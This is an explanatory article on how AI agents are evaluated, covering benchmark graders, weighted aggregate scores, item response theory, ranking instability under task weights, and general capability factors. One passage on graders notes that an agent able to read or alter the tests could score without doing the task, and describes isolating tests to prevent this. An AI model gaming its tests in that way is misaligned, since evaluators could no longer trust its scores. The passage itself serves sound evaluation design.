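# Task-conditional and adaptive evaluation of AI agents

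## What an agent benchmark measures and how a score is computed

Task-conditional and adaptive evaluation are two ways of testing AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out work over many steps, such as repairing software or booking a flight. The usual way to test an agent is to run it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks, and report the percentage it completed. Task-conditional evaluation reports that percentage separately for each kind of task. Adaptive evaluation uses the agent's results so far to choose its next task. Both methods, like the ordinary percentage, start from records of which agent passed which task.

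### One task, from instruction to verdict

A language model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out that a model can request a tool, but other software has to run it. That software is the scaffold, which consists of the tools, the prompts, the memory and the loop that feeds each result back to the model. The agent is the model and the scaffold together. The US standards agency NIST (2026) similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools.

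Many developers call the scaffold a "harness", which can be confused with the evaluation harness, the separate software that sets up a task, records the run and checks the result. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) calls the two the "agent harness" and the "evaluation harness".

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example of a software task in which an application lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty, and the agent has to fix the bug. Suppose a benchmark contains this task and handles it the same way as SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects.

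Designers prepare each task before any agent runs. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components for each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work: a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment), a set of tests, and a reference solution, which proves that the task can be solved. The login task needs the same four components, and its container holds the application's code as it stood before the repair.

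The evaluation harness starts the container and passes the instruction to the agent. The scaffold combines the instruction with descriptions of the available tools and sends both to the model. The model replies with a request, perhaps to open the file that handles logins. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or the time runs out. The result is a patch, a set of changes to the code.

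The grader turns the result of a run into a score. For software, it is normally a program that runs tests, and the research group Epoch AI describes two sets of them for SWE-bench Verified. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code. In the login example, one of them would submit an empty password and check that the application refuses it. Pass-to-Pass tests passed before the repair and must still pass after it, which catches a patch that blocks empty passwords by blocking every login. The agent scores 1 on the task if both sets pass and 0 otherwise, regardless of the steps it took.

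An agent that could read or alter the tests might score 1 without doing the task, so designers keep the tests out of its reach. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) keeps the reference answers in a directory the agent cannot see. The current version of Terminal-Bench runs the grader in a second container, which receives only the files the agent left behind.

Some tasks can't be graded as clearly by tests. For a research report or a conversation with a customer, the grader may be a second language model with a written list of criteria, or a human expert. Even for the login task, Anthropic's sketch adds a model-based check of code quality and automatic checks for style and security. The designer then has to decide whether a run must satisfy every grader or only reach a combined total, and this choice can determine whether the run passes.

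An agent can also score 0 because the task was badly designed. Anthropic mentions a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, where an instruction asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it in one particular place. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) accordingly counts the tool interfaces and the environment's starting state as part of the test's input, along with the written instruction.

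### From single results to an aggregate score

A task suite is the set of tasks on which agents are tested, each with its environment and its grader. The results of running many agents on one suite form a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI systems, calls this table the response matrix. The textbook's matrix for SWE-bench Verified covers 134 agents and 500 tasks. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running one agent on that benchmark at $350 to $500, a figure that dates from 2024.

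Each leaderboard row is for one combination of model and scaffold, so a model can appear in several rows. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Claude 5 Fable appears once with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and once with Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's makers.

Agents can behave differently from run to run, so evaluators often give an agent several attempts, or trials, at each task. A cell of the table then holds a fraction, such as three passes out of four. The most common summary of these trials is pass@1, the average chance of success on a single attempt. Two others are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the stricter pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent passes a task 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times.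 Below, "success rate" means pass@1.

The aggregate score summarizes the whole row in one number, usually the mean success rate. For Terminal-Bench, according to Epoch AI, it is the percentage of tasks solved, generally averaged over several runs of the entire set. When Terminal-Bench 3.0 was released in 2026, with 74 tasks in 7 domains, the top entry was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold, at 34.4%.

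A mean of this sort looks as if it treats all tasks alike, and task by task it does. Type by type it does not. Sort the N tasks of a suite into types, with nₖ tasks of type k, and let pₖ be the agent's success rate on type k. The expected number of passes is the sum of nₖpₖ over all the types. Dividing by N gives

S = Σₖ wₖ pₖ, where wₖ = nₖ / N.

The aggregate score is therefore a weighted sum over task types, where the weight wₖ is type k's share of the test. Even an "unweighted" average is weighted by the proportions in which the designers happened to include each type.

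For example, the original, larger SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 software projects. Epoch AI counted 850 from just one, the web framework Django, which therefore accounts for 37% of the score. A hypothetical agent that solves 70% of the Django tasks and 40% of the tasks from each of the other eleven projects would have an unweighted score of 0.37 × 70% + 0.63 × 40%, or about 51%. If each project had contributed the same number of tasks, Django's weight would be one twelfth and the same agent would score 42.5%.

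The grouping into types is a convenience. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) gives a more general definition without it. The paper defines a test battery as a collection of tasks together with a probability distribution over them, and the score as the agent's expected result on a task drawn from that distribution. Under this definition, the distribution is part of the benchmark even if nobody wrote it down.

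### Test distribution and target distribution

Each success rate pₖ in the formula is a task-conditional score, which is an agent's expected result on a given kind of task. Tasks can be grouped by subject area or software project, as above, or by difficulty or a required ability, such as keeping track of a long document. The score is estimated by averaging the agent's row over only the columns for that kind of task.

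The weights wₖ make up the test distribution, the proportions in which kinds of task appear in the test. Somebody who wants to use the agent has other proportions in mind: those of their own work. These form the target distribution. Write vₖ for the share of type k in the intended use, and the success rate to expect there is

T = Σₖ vₖ pₖ.

The published score differs from this by S − T = Σₖ (wₖ − vₖ) pₖ. The error is zero if the test has the same mix of task types as the work. It is also zero if the agent is equally good at every type, because both sets of weights add up to one. Otherwise the score can be too high or too low. The invented agent's unweighted score of 51% is too low for a team that spends 90% of its time on Django, where its expected success rate is 67%, and too high for a team that works only on the other projects, where it is 40%.

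Replacing one set of weights with another assumes that pₖ stays the same, so that an agent that solves 70% of the benchmark's Django tasks would also solve 70% of the team's. That may be false. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a model that scores 95% on medical questions from textbooks and is then used in a clinic, where the questions are noisier and some of the information is ambiguous. Both sets of questions are "medical", so reweighting by task type can't correct for a difference in the model's accuracy between them.

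This problem is easy to confuse with the narrower one of generalising from a benchmark's questions to similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's 2026 publication on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error because they must allow for chance in which questions were included. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across the wider universe. But that universe still resembles the benchmark, so adding more tasks in the same proportions shrinks the margin of error around S without reducing the distance from S to T.

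### The Rasch model

Conditioning on difficulty needs a scale of difficulty, and the standard way to build one comes from educational testing. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict success on a task from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, with both placed on one scale. The Rasch model is the simplest of them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

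The predicted chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When they are equal, the exponential is 1 and the chance is 50%. For an agent with ability 1.2 and a task with difficulty 0, exp(−1.2) is about 0.30 and 1/1.30 is about 0.77, so the predicted chance is 77%. On a task with difficulty 2, the gap is −0.8 and the same agent's chance falls to 31%.

The first of those figures is realistic. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of computer security work, includes a Rasch analysis of eleven agents that each attempted 250 tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for a top tier (which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), 61% for a middle tier, and 42% for the rest. Sixty-six tasks had an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent's predicted success rate on them was below 50%.

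The zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. "Twice as able" therefore means nothing here, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Differences in ability do have a meaning. If one agent's ability is one unit higher than another's, its odds of success on the same task are about 2.7 times as large. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* shows that the task's difficulty cancels out of this ratio, so the ratio is the same for easy and hard tasks. This makes it possible to compare agents that took different tasks, provided the difficulties are already known. Adaptive testing depends on this, and so does linking, which puts scores from different tests on one scale using shared tasks or shared agents.

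If the Rasch model holds exactly and every agent takes the same tasks, the number of tasks an agent passes contains all the information in the results about its ability, regardless of which tasks it passed. The abilities in *CWE-bench* accordingly give the same order as the ordinary success rates. The model makes the strong assumption that the order of the agents is the same on every task, which fails if one agent is better at mathematics and another at coding. Somewhat richer IRT models give each task a second number, its discrimination, which describes how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains.

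*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that a task's fitted difficulty may also reflect how strict its grader is or a flaw that makes the task infeasible, and that an agent's fitted ability may also reflect the quality of its scaffold. Some researchers instead measure difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. The time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, uses this measure.

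Conditioning on task type keeps the pₖ separate, so readers can weight them to match their own work instead of using the test's weights. They can also see where two agents with the same average differ.

By choosing tasks adaptively, testers can estimate an agent's ability just as precisely with fewer runs. They pick the tasks whose results will narrow the estimate most. Fisher information is the usual measure of this, and under the Rasch model it is highest when a task's difficulty matches the agent's ability. To find weaknesses, testers can use earlier results to choose tasks that the agent is likely to fail.

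## How an average over tasks can hide or reverse differences between agents

Suppose agent A succeeds on 80% of coding tasks, 50% of web research tasks and 35% of customer service tasks, while agent B succeeds on 60% of each. Gaps this large between task types do occur. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) mentions an industrial maintenance benchmark where the pass rate fell from 84% on bearings to 43% on motors, although the tasks had the same format.

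Which agent has the higher average depends on the mix of tasks:

| Mix of tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One third of each type | 55% | 60% |
| 70% coding, 15% each of the others | 69% | 60% |
| 47% coding, the rest split equally | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, someone who saw only the two average scores would think the agents were interchangeable, even though A is 20 points better at coding and 25 points worse at customer service.

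A averages 42.5% on the other two task types. If coding makes up a share c of the work and the rest is split equally between those two, A's score is 80c + 42.5(1 − c), or 42.5 + 37.5c. This equals B's 60 when c is 17.5/37.5, or about 47%, and A leads above that point. The crossing point falls to 33% if all the other work is web research and rises to 56% if it is all customer service. A team can therefore choose A if coding is more than 56% of its work, or B if it is less than 33%, without knowing how the rest is divided.

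A's overall lead over B is Σₖ wₖdₖ, where wₖ is the weight of type k and dₖ is A's lead on that type, here +20, −10 and −25 points. If no dₖ is negative, no weights can put A behind. If one dₖ is positive and another is negative, either agent can lead overall if nearly all the weight is on a type where it does better. So the order is the same for all weights only if one agent is at least as good as the other on every type, which decision theorists call dominance.

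Dominance also depends on how narrow the task types are. Suppose one agent succeeds on 65% of every kind of task and dominates B, which succeeds on 60% of web research tasks. If B's 60% combines 90% on quick lookups with 30% on long reports, B is the better agent for lookups, and splitting web research into those two types ends the other agent's dominance. Splitting a type can't create dominance where there was none. On a broad suite, close competitors will rarely dominate each other unless a general factor raises one agent's results everywhere. Such a factor is the main argument for a single score.

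### Mean, minimum and maximum

The weighted mean suits a buyer with a steady stream of mixed work, for whom a success on one task makes up for a failure on another. Given 1,000 tasks a month in the 70/15/15 mix, A would complete about 690 and B 600. If all tasks are worth the same, only these totals matter to this buyer.

A company that promises its customers dependable service, whatever they ask for, can't make up for failed refunds with good results on coding. The relevant summary is the minimum, the agent's success rate on its worst type of task. B's minimum is 60% and A's is 35%, so B is the better choice even if most requests are about code.

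The maximum makes more sense for a dangerous-capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. If the three types of task were three ways of attacking a power grid, an attacker would need only one that works and would use A for the one where it succeeds 80% of the time. Averaging in the two weaker methods would give A a score of 55% and make it look safer than B.

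The minimum and the maximum need no weights, but they depend on which task types are included. Adding a type can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum. Chance also affects both more than it affects the mean. If an agent's true success rate is 50% on each of five types and it is tested on 20 tasks of each, the lowest measured rate will be about 37% on average and the highest about 63%. A cautious safety evaluator who uses the maximum may accept an overestimate, but a buyer who relies on the minimum will tend to underrate every agent, especially those tested on few tasks per type.

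In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) likened averaging to an "and" operator, because a poor result on any one task can ruin a model's chances, and objected that this favors well-rounded models over specialists. An "and" operator is more like taking the minimum score, since an average penalizes a weak task type only in proportion to its weight. That is why A can lead despite scoring 35% on customer service. But when many types are weighted equally, a specialist has little chance, so the objection is fair for the benchmarks they had in mind.

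### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Averaging treats ten points on coding as worth the same as ten points on customer service. One way to avoid this is to combine only the rankings and ignore the size of the gaps. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) describes this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. It calls benchmarks that combine rankings "ordinal" and benchmarks that average scores "cardinal". A common ordinal score is the win rate, which is how often a model outranks its opponents across all tasks.

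The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no such voting method can meet four reasonable conditions at once when there are three or more candidates. The method should turn any possible set of votes into a consistent ranking. It should place X above Y whenever every voter does, and no single voter should always decide the result. Finally, the order of X and Y should depend only on how the voters order those two, a condition the win rate fails.

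B outranks A on two of the three task types, so B has the higher win rate. Agents C and D then join the leaderboard. C scores 75% on coding, 45% on web research and 30% on customer service, and D scores 70%, 45% and 30%. Both are worse than A on all three types, but both beat B at coding. A now wins seven of its nine comparisons (three opponents on three types) and B wins six. Adding C and D has moved A ahead of B on win rate without changing either agent's average score.

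Reversals like this are easy to find in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity. In 44 subjects, it found a case where adding one more model reversed the order of two models already in the ranking. Majority voting, which places X above Y if most of the measures favor X, avoids this problem but can produce cycles. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. The study found such cycles in 51 subjects. Both counts would probably be lower for an agent leaderboard based only on success rates, because measures such as accuracy and speed conflict more than two sets of coding tasks would.

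Arrow's theorem doesn't show that a fair overall ranking is impossible, as is sometimes claimed. It doesn't apply to averaged scores, because these use the size of the gaps between agents as well as their order. But Zhang and Hardt point out a drawback of averaging, which is that it rewards work on tasks where progress is easier.

The theorem also concerns methods that must work for every possible set of votes, and real benchmarks may never produce the sets that cause problems. Majority voting gives no cycles if the models can be placed along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the models on either side of it lower the farther away they are. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them (41%) this pattern held in all 57 subjects.

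Different voting methods may also agree. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) used four methods to rank entries from 25 teams in a 2024 contest where agents negotiated and cooperated in simulated social situations. All four methods gave the same top three. Scores varied greatly between scenarios, so methods can agree on the top agents even when agents don't do equally well everywhere.

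### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt defined two quantities to measure how bad the problem is, which Arrow's theorem doesn't do. Diversity is how much the tasks' rankings differ, from 0 if all tasks give the same order to 1 if the orders look random. Sensitivity is the largest change in the overall ranking that an irrelevant change to the benchmark can cause.

For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change is to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order. It affects the average ranking in the same way as giving the task a smaller weight, so the experiment amounts to searching for the weights that change the ranking most.

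Diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 across seven benchmarks of language and vision models. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, diversity was 0.13 and the worst weights reversed the order of 12% of all pairs of models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, diversity was 0.82 and the worst weights reversed the order of 54% of pairs.

These are worst cases, since the search could make one task count at least a hundred times as much as another. When no task could count more than twice as much as any other, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still changed order. Zhang and Hardt also studied eleven ordinal benchmarks, where the irrelevant change was adding lower-ranked models. The correlation there was weaker, at 0.61, perhaps because they had to fill in missing scores.

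The dominance rule explains most of this. If every task ranks the models in the same order, the leading model stays first under any weights. The more the rankings differ between tasks, the more the overall order depends on the weights. Stability isn't a merit in itself, since a benchmark made of one task copied a hundred times would be perfectly stable. An unstable ranking on a diverse benchmark is a sign that the best model depends on what it will be used for.

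Dehghani and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier by leaving tasks out, which is the same as giving them zero weight. They took about 55 language models, many of them variants of the same design, and computed the winner for each of the 70 ways of choosing four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Six different models came first, and the 70 selections gave almost 60 different top-three rankings. They called this the "benchmark lottery", because a method's reputation depended partly on which tasks the field happened to adopt. SuperGLUE is one of the least diverse benchmarks by Zhang and Hardt's measure, so even mild disagreement between tasks can decide the winner when the competitors are close.

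Could theory fix the weights once and for all? The best-known attempt is Legg and Hutter's measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It averages an agent's performance V over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. But program length depends on the language used (the "reference machine"), which someone has to choose.

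Even an average over all computable environments needs a choice of weights, and that choice can decide the result. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the reference machine can be chosen so that any single environment determines almost all of an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the measure favors agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100, but those at or below 100 account for nearly all of the score.

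### Whether agents' rankings carry over to other tasks

The evidence so far has mostly been about language models that answer questions. For agents, researchers usually compare two rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 means that about 83% of pairs of agents are in the same order in both rankings. With a correlation of 0.32, about 61% are, compared with 50% by chance.

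Rankings hold up well if the new tasks come from the same benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tried to predict the full rankings on eight agent benchmarks from a selection of their tasks. The best selection method ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly even in the hardest of the five setups. An average also gives some information about performance on other tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found a positive association between models' mean scores and their published results elsewhere for every benchmark it examined, although the samples were small.

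How closely two benchmarks' rankings agree depends on how similar their tasks are. Rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, had correlations of 0.44, 0.59 and 0.67 with rankings on three general benchmarks of charts, science questions and images. The correlation between its spatial planning tasks and another benchmark's tasks in physical space was 0.895 over 12 models. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports that Exgentic, a project for evaluating general-purpose agents, found correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 between six dissimilar benchmarks. One benchmark's leaderboard is a poor guide to another's at the bottom of that range and a fairly good one at the top.

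The 2025 AssetOpsBench contest, a smaller but more detailed case, tested agents that answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which failures of a cooling machine its sensors can detect. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered, but only 11 completed both tracks. Teams improved the instructions for drawing up a plan in the planning track and the software that carries out the plan in the execution track. All teams used the same language model, so they competed only on the scaffold.

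The order of the top two teams depended on the weights given to planning and execution. Smart Maintenance Crew scored 56.5 on planning and 57.3 on execution, while WaterLevel scored 60.0 and 54.6. The organizers gave execution 60% of the weight, and Smart Maintenance Crew won by 0.2 points. WaterLevel would have won with any execution weight below about 56%, and by 0.4 points with equal weights.

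One component of the score, nominally worth 10%, was mistakenly scaled from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect on the total. Putting it on the same scale would also have made WaterLevel the winner. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weight and scale, some of them extreme, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

The contest also had a public leaderboard based on 11 tasks and a hidden test based on 11 others. In planning, the public and hidden scores correlated at 0.69 across 20 teams (an appendix gives 0.62). In execution, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. Patel and colleagues conclude that public standing in execution does not predict hidden performance.

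Thirteen teams are too few for so firm a conclusion. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.35 to 0.87 for planning and −0.64 to 0.45 for execution. So the public planning scores did predict the hidden ones, but how well is unclear. For execution, a moderate positive relationship is still possible, though a strong one is unlikely. The two intervals barely overlap, so public scores probably did predict hidden ones less well for execution than for planning.

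Chance may account for much of the reshuffling. With 11 tasks, a score can have a standard error of up to 15 points from luck alone. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, that much noise would limit the expected correlation to about 0.3, even if ability carried over perfectly. The organizers also selected each team's best public entry, which favors lucky runs and helps explain why hidden planning scores were 11 points lower on average.

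Both tests drew on the same five categories in the same proportions, and most hidden tasks closely resembled public ones, so a change in the mix of tasks can't be the cause. The contest is good evidence that the choice of weights can determine the winner and that 11 tasks are too few to rank teams this close together, but it is weak evidence that agent rankings fail on new kinds of work.

### Ranking by predictive validity

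*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a position paper from June 2026, draws partly on these results (Dhaval Patel of IBM is first author of both papers). It argues that leaderboards should be judged by predictive validity, the correlation between agents' ranks on the test and their ranks on tasks outside it. It proposes three increasingly difficult checks to measure this. The first holds back a random part of the benchmark. The second ranks agents on five sets of tasks and tests them on a sixth, for instance moving from cooling machines to hydraulic pumps. The third keeps the tasks but rewords them, renames the equipment or adds irrelevant details.

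A correlation describes a whole leaderboard and can't rank an individual agent, so the paper also defines a score for each one:

PV = α × mean − β × (variation in rank across the three checks) − γ × (spread of scores across tasks)

The spread is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The evaluator would choose α, β and γ so that the resulting ranking best predicts the ranks in the two harder checks.

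Patel, El Maghraoui and their co-authors have not yet run this experiment. They expect correlations below 0.85 on at least two of the three checks, and one of the top three agents to drop out of the top five in at least 10% of trials. If these and two further conditions fail, they promise to publish the position as refuted. The 0.85 threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because noise alone will push the correlation below 0.85 in a small test. A fair trial would compare the result with what chance would produce for the same number of tasks.

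The score's last term penalizes uneven results, so it would tend to mark agent A down even for a team that needs it mostly for coding and would be right to choose it. The term is also very crude when tasks are simply passed or failed, because the interquartile range is 1 for an agent that passes 60% of tasks and 0 for one that passes 80%. α, β and γ are also weights, fitted to whichever outside tasks the evaluator picked. All three checks stay within AssetOpsBench, and the paper acknowledges that it has no data connecting its rankings to results in actual use. Testing an agent on unfamiliar tasks is a sensible precaution for a buyer who doesn't know what work is coming, but one who does can reweight the success rates by task type to match that work.

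## When a single score is enough

A single score would be enough if a general ability put one agent ahead on every type of task, but it can be the better guide even when leads vary somewhat between types. Suppose two agents each attempt 20 tasks of each of five types and succeed about half the time. The measured lead on one type has a standard error of about 16 points, compared with 7 for the lead over all 100 tasks. The overall lead is therefore a more accurate predictor of which agent will do better at, say, web research than the lead on that type alone, unless the true leads have a standard deviation across types above about 16 points. The leads between agents A and B (+20, −10 and −25) vary more than that, so their scores by type are worth having.

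General scores also help predict how an agent would do on benchmarks it hasn't been run on. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found scores for only 23% of the combinations. They hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest, using an overall level and two other numbers for each model. Half the predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score.

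### The general factor

Principal component analysis is the usual way to check for a general ability. It takes a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

The first component's share of the variance depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If K benchmarks, all put on the same scale, correlate equally with one another at r, the share is

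r + (1 − r) / K.

For 12 unrelated benchmarks this is 8%. With correlations of 0.5, it is 54%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The first component explains about half the variance and all its weights are positive, so a model that does well on one of these benchmarks tends to do well on the rest. The twelve largest weights lie between 0.19 and 0.30, so no single benchmark dominates the component.

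Epoch checked which components could be due to chance using parallel analysis, which compares them with components from random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline, and those after it looked like noise. The second component gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness".

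Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found four Claude models among the top five on their second component. But coding and long-document tests were at the same end as the Claude models, while agentic web search and competition mathematics were at the other. The mathematics tests date from 2026 and the Claude models from 2024 and 2025, so this component may partly separate old tests from new ones. Claude models do seem to have a distinctive profile, but "good at agentic tasks" is an unreliable description of it.

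Epoch's data choices affect the result. It kept benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores, and took each model's best result across reasoning settings. It filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. Doing so probably exaggerates the first component, since a model with an unusual, untested weakness receives a score typical of its peers. The eight-score minimum probably does too, because specialized models seldom appear on that many benchmarks. Leaving out older benchmarks has the opposite effect because it removes many of the weakest models.

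The filled gaps can't fully explain the first component's large share of the variance. In the blocks of their table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos analyzed without gaps, it still accounted for 78% to 90%. These blocks were small, though, and the one with the most models (42) covered only four benchmarks.

In a separate study that did not fill in missing scores, Epoch AI computed rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, two benchmarks would rank about 80% of pairs of models in the same order if they were in the same category, and about 75% if they were not. These results suggest that a coding score predicts how models rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts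 how they rank on another coding test.

### Models of the same date

These correlations cover models of very different ages. As Epoch AI points out, its data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Two benchmarks could correlate strongly for this reason alone, even if success on one did not predict success on the other among models released in the same month.

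Release date is a good proxy for general capability. On the scale in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which combines many benchmarks, capability had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models, so release date alone would put about 85% of pairs in the right order by capability. A buyer choosing among agents released this month needs to know how much general capability still varies after controlling for release date.

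Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a time trend to each of five benchmarks and analyzed how far models were above or below it. Removing the trend cut the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The correlations between benchmarks were then all positive and averaged 0.71, so a model that was above the trend on one benchmark was usually above it on the others. But the analysis covered only 19 models, and the benchmarks were exam questions and short programming exercises.

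Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, repeated the exercise on a July 2026 leaderboard with 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and other tests of agentic or professional work. The first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Many configurations were the same model at different effort settings. With only one configuration per model, the share fell from 90% to 66%. In both analyses, the first factor still accounted for most of the shared variance.

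Removing the trend also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because developers have learned how to improve them. The adjusted figures therefore apply to the buyer's narrower question and don't show that the original factor was an illusion.

Model size has a similar effect to release date. A small model scores lower than a large one of the same age on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied open models on 19 reasoning tasks and found that controlling for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Three flagship models released in the same month differ little in age and probably less in size than the models in these studies, so the general factor probably separates them less well than the figures above suggest.

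Krakauer argues that the factor is also weakening as developers specialize. Its share was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among seven from mid-2024, and 64% among four later ones. The last figure is not evidence of a decline, because random scores for four models on four tests would give the first component a share of about 60%. The drop from 92% to 80% is based on 15 models and could easily be chance.

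Most of this evidence comes from models answering questions, but a general factor also appears in agents' results. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in two scaffolds. When all the models used the same scaffold, the first component explained 74% of the variance. With both scaffolds included, it explained 67%, and a second component, which explained 10%, separated one group of scaffolds from the other. The first component's share was larger because the models varied so widely, from flagships down to GPT-5-nano.

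### How many factors there are

Studies of similar data report between one and eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the first factor explained almost 70%, but that up to three factors exceeded chance. Kearns kept five factors, and Zhu lists earlier work that found one, three and eight.

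Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding which factors to keep. The study with eight factors used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any component that explains more variance than one average benchmark, and with 44 benchmarks, several components can pass. Parallel analysis is usually stricter, especially in small samples. In Zhu's data, a second component needed the variance of 1.57 benchmarks to beat random data but had only 0.91. A weak but real second ability could miss that threshold simply because there were only 96 rows. The number of factors can also depend on the tests, because 19 separate reasoning tasks, as in Kearns's data, can reveal distinctions that disappear when a benchmark's results are combined into one total.

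For someone choosing an agent, it matters more whether the extra factors improve predictions. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small gain reversed with methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted the data less well.

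*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using individual answers from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. A statistical model with only a general factor was tested on pairs of answers it had not seen, one right and one wrong. It gave the right answer the higher probability of being correct 90% of the time. Adding a factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Most such data probably contain a second factor, but the general factor accounts for most of the predictive accuracy.

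Tests with different names don't necessarily measure different abilities. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined twelve tests of how well models understand physical scenes and found that general capability accounted for roughly half of the agreement between the tests.

Safety is an exception, because an average of safety benchmarks would not measure a common underlying ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely and found a median correlation between them of only 0.22 across 18 models. Parallel analysis of the rankings retained no factors. Two benchmarks with that correlation agree on which of two models ranks higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

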